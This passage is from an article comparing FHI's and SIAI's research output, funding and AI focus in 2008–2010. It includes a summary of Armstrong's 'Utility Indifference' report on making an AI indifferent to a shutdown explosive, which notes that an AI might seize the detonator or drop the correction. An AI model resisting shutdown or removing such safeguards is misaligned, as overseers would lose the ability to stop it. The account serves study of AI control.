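The most-cited paper had more time to be cited than its 2009 journal publication suggests, because Bostrom had put a draft on his website in 2006. Without that paper, the total falls to 20 citations. Sotala then added 15 for the brain emulation roadmap, making 35, and separately noted 22 for *Human Enhancement*.

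SIAI's 15 papers from 2008–2010 had one citation in total. Much of its effort had gone into work other than papers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an SIAI research fellow, had written about a million words of online essays on rationality, known as the Sequences. LessWrong, founded in 2009, had drawn over a million unique visitors by the end of 2010. FHI also claimed some credit for the site, but Sotala credited it to SIAI because Yudkowsky had done so much of the work. Shulman described FHI's part as mainly an endorsement, a link and Hanson's writing on an earlier blog.

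SIAI also ran a large public conference, the Singularity Summit, in each of the three years. One commenter thought the Summits were more successful than FHI's small events. Another replied that the two were completely different, since the Summits were meant to spread a message to the public and FHI's events were academic conferences.

The two organisations had similar amounts of money. SIAI's revenue was $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009, against an estimated $711,000 for FHI in 2008–09. The FHI figure is about 13% above SIAI's 2009 revenue, a difference well within the uncertainty of the estimate. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's review of the charity's tax filings, notes that SIAI reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, almost a fifth of that year's revenue.

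Sotala found it hard to say which organisation deserved the donation, but thought FHI's accomplishments "seem a lot more impressive overall". Sotala's main reservation was that FHI focused less on AI. SIAI was also changing. Its former director of research had left, and Yudkowsky had stopped writing the Sequences, possibly SIAI's biggest achievement of the period.

### How well the comparison holds up

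Sotala doubted that the citation counts meant much, because papers from 2010 had barely had time to attract any citations. "Anthropic Shadow", for example, appeared in the tenth issue of *Risk Analysis* for 2010, less than a year before Sotala's search. In it, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people underestimate some catastrophes because nobody survives the worst ones to record them. The paper later featured among the key publications in *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, the Research Excellence Framework's case study of FHI's work. The Framework is the UK's national assessment of university research.

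The counts were also rough, because Google Scholar included self-citations and some pages that Sotala thought should not have counted.

Some commenters thought the two organisations were trying to do different things. One, who worked for SIAI, called them complementary because FHI could use Oxford's name to make existential risk respectable, while SIAI was free to try odd projects that brought in new people. If that is right, citations measure success at FHI's aims much better than at SIAI's. But nobody in the discussion had a good way to measure the influence of the essays, so the objection weakens the case for FHI but doesn't show that SIAI did better.

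For a donor worried about existential risk, the most damaging objection was that much of FHI's work was on other topics. Two-thirds of the citations, for example, went to the cognitive enhancement paper. "Probing the Improbable" had five, which clearly count as existential risk, and Sotala did not break down the last 15 by topic. So FHI's journal articles on existential risk had between five and 20 citations. That is still more than SIAI's one, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

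### How much of the work was about AI

Very few of FHI's finished publications from 2008–2010 were about AI. Its online list has about 50 entries for those years, and only one title is plainly about making AI safe, a short technical report by the mathematician Stuart Armstrong. Two more are about brain emulation. The list includes duplicates and papers by unpaid associates, but correcting it would not add much work on AI.

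Sandberg's publication list, which gives a topic for each item, supports the same conclusion. Of the 13 items from 2008–2010, seven are on enhancement, four on existential or catastrophic risk, one on brain emulation and one on general ethics. None is labelled "artificial intelligence".

Titles can miss some AI work, such as Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Even so, SIAI's output was very different. Eight of ten papers and talks from 2009 listed in *SIAI—An Examination* have titles about AI. A donor who cared only about AI could reasonably have preferred SIAI despite the citation counts.

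FHI published its two most relevant works, on brain emulation and on AI control, as technical reports rather than journal articles or book chapters. According to its *Archived Papers* page, FHI used this format for work that was too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interest for a journal.

#### The brain emulation roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out what it would take to copy a particular human brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain's structure in detail, identify its neurons and connections from the images, and run the resulting model on a computer. Unlike a simulation, which only has to reproduce a system's outward behaviour, an emulation must also reproduce the internal processes that cause that behaviour.

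The plan depends on the idea that one can copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought. It would be enough to know its parts, how they connect and the local rules for how each one changes from moment to moment.

The computing power needed to emulate a human brain depends on how much detail the emulation requires. A fairly simple model of firing neurons would need about 10¹⁸ calculations a second, while a model that follows electrical activity within each neuron would need about 10²². Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the second model is detailed enough, human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century.

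Their own tables make that conclusion look optimistic. If computers improved as fast as supercomputers had, a $1 million machine could run the more detailed model by 2033. On the slower trend for ordinary computers, that would take until 2068, or until about 2049 for a project with $1 billion to spend. They called the roadmap a first draft.

It is doubtful whether the emulation roadmap counts as AI research. Sandberg and Bostrom contrasted emulation with AI, where they thought there was no clear way to measure how far off success was. Their workshop also set aside social consequences and ethics, so the roadmap is mainly about feasibility.

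#### "Utility Indifference"

The other report, Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), is directly about AI safety. Armstrong imagined an AI that people could blow up if it turned against them. A clever AI would seize the detonator first, so he proposed making the AI indifferent to being blown up, which would leave it no reason to interfere.

Suppose the AI has a utility function, *u*, which gives every possible outcome a score, and acts to get the highest score it can expect. Now link the explosives to a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, so that X = 1 almost certainly sets them off and X = 0 does not. For any history leading up to X, let U₁ be the AI's average score if X = 1 and U₀ its average score if X = 0. Armstrong leaves the scores alone where X = 0, but changes them where X = 1:

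new score = *u* − U₁ + U₀

If the AI's expected score is 10 when it survives and 0 when it does not, the formula adds 10 to every outcome in which X = 1, so both branches average 10. Armstrong proved that, before X happens, the AI's decisions do not depend on the probability that X = 1. People using this method must be able to change the AI's utility function, but they do not need to understand its goals.

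Armstrong acknowledged that people would probably be unable to sort all possible worlds into the groups the method requires, and that having the AI do it could be dangerous. He also acknowledged that an AI that rewrote itself might drop the correction, or place more value on defecting in situations where X never happens.

Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates Armstrong's research fellowship to September 2011, the year after the report, so FHI may have paid little or nothing for its only clearly AI safety publication of the period.

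### The turn to AI

FHI was doing more on AI by 2010 than its publications suggest. Armstrong's report cites an "upcoming" paper with Bostrom, Ord and Sandberg on "oracle AI", an AI that only answers questions. The paper seems to have become "Thinking Inside the Box", which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2012.

The larger project was Bostrom's book on existential risk, whose chapter on AI became *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom was already spending time on the book in 2008–2010, but the counts for those years include none of that work.

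FHI was also losing interest in enhancement. Sandberg writes that by 2010 enhancement still attracted academic and public attention, but its likely effects over the coming years seemed minor compared with those of AI and global catastrophic risks. At its first AI conference, in January 2011, FHI gave participants an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded AI company DeepMind, spoke at the conference. FHI hired Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers.

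The change soon showed in FHI's publication list. Nine of the 12 entries for 2012 are about AI. Four of those are by Vincent Müller, who according to Rice didn't join until 2013, but even without them, five of the remaining eight entries are about AI.

### What did a publication cost?

FHI's budget came to roughly £16,500 per article or chapter, assuming two years at the estimated 2008–09 level of £462,000. That makes £924,000 for 22 articles and 34 chapters.

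The second year's budget is unknown, which alone makes the figure unreliable. The lowest and highest estimates for 2009–10 in the section on FHI's income give a possible cost of between about £12,500 and £18,400.

FHI also did not pay for all the work. Ord was first author on "Probing the Improbable" and Ćirković on "Anthropic Shadow", and both were unpaid associates. Some of the writing was done before the period, as with the cognitive enhancement paper. On the other hand, FHI's money paid for lectures, policy advice and the beginnings of *Superintelligence*, all of which the calculation excludes from output.

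The average can't be used to estimate what existential-risk research cost, because papers on enhancement and on human extinction count equally in it. It is of no use for AI safety, because "Utility Indifference" was a technical report and so is not among the 56 publications.
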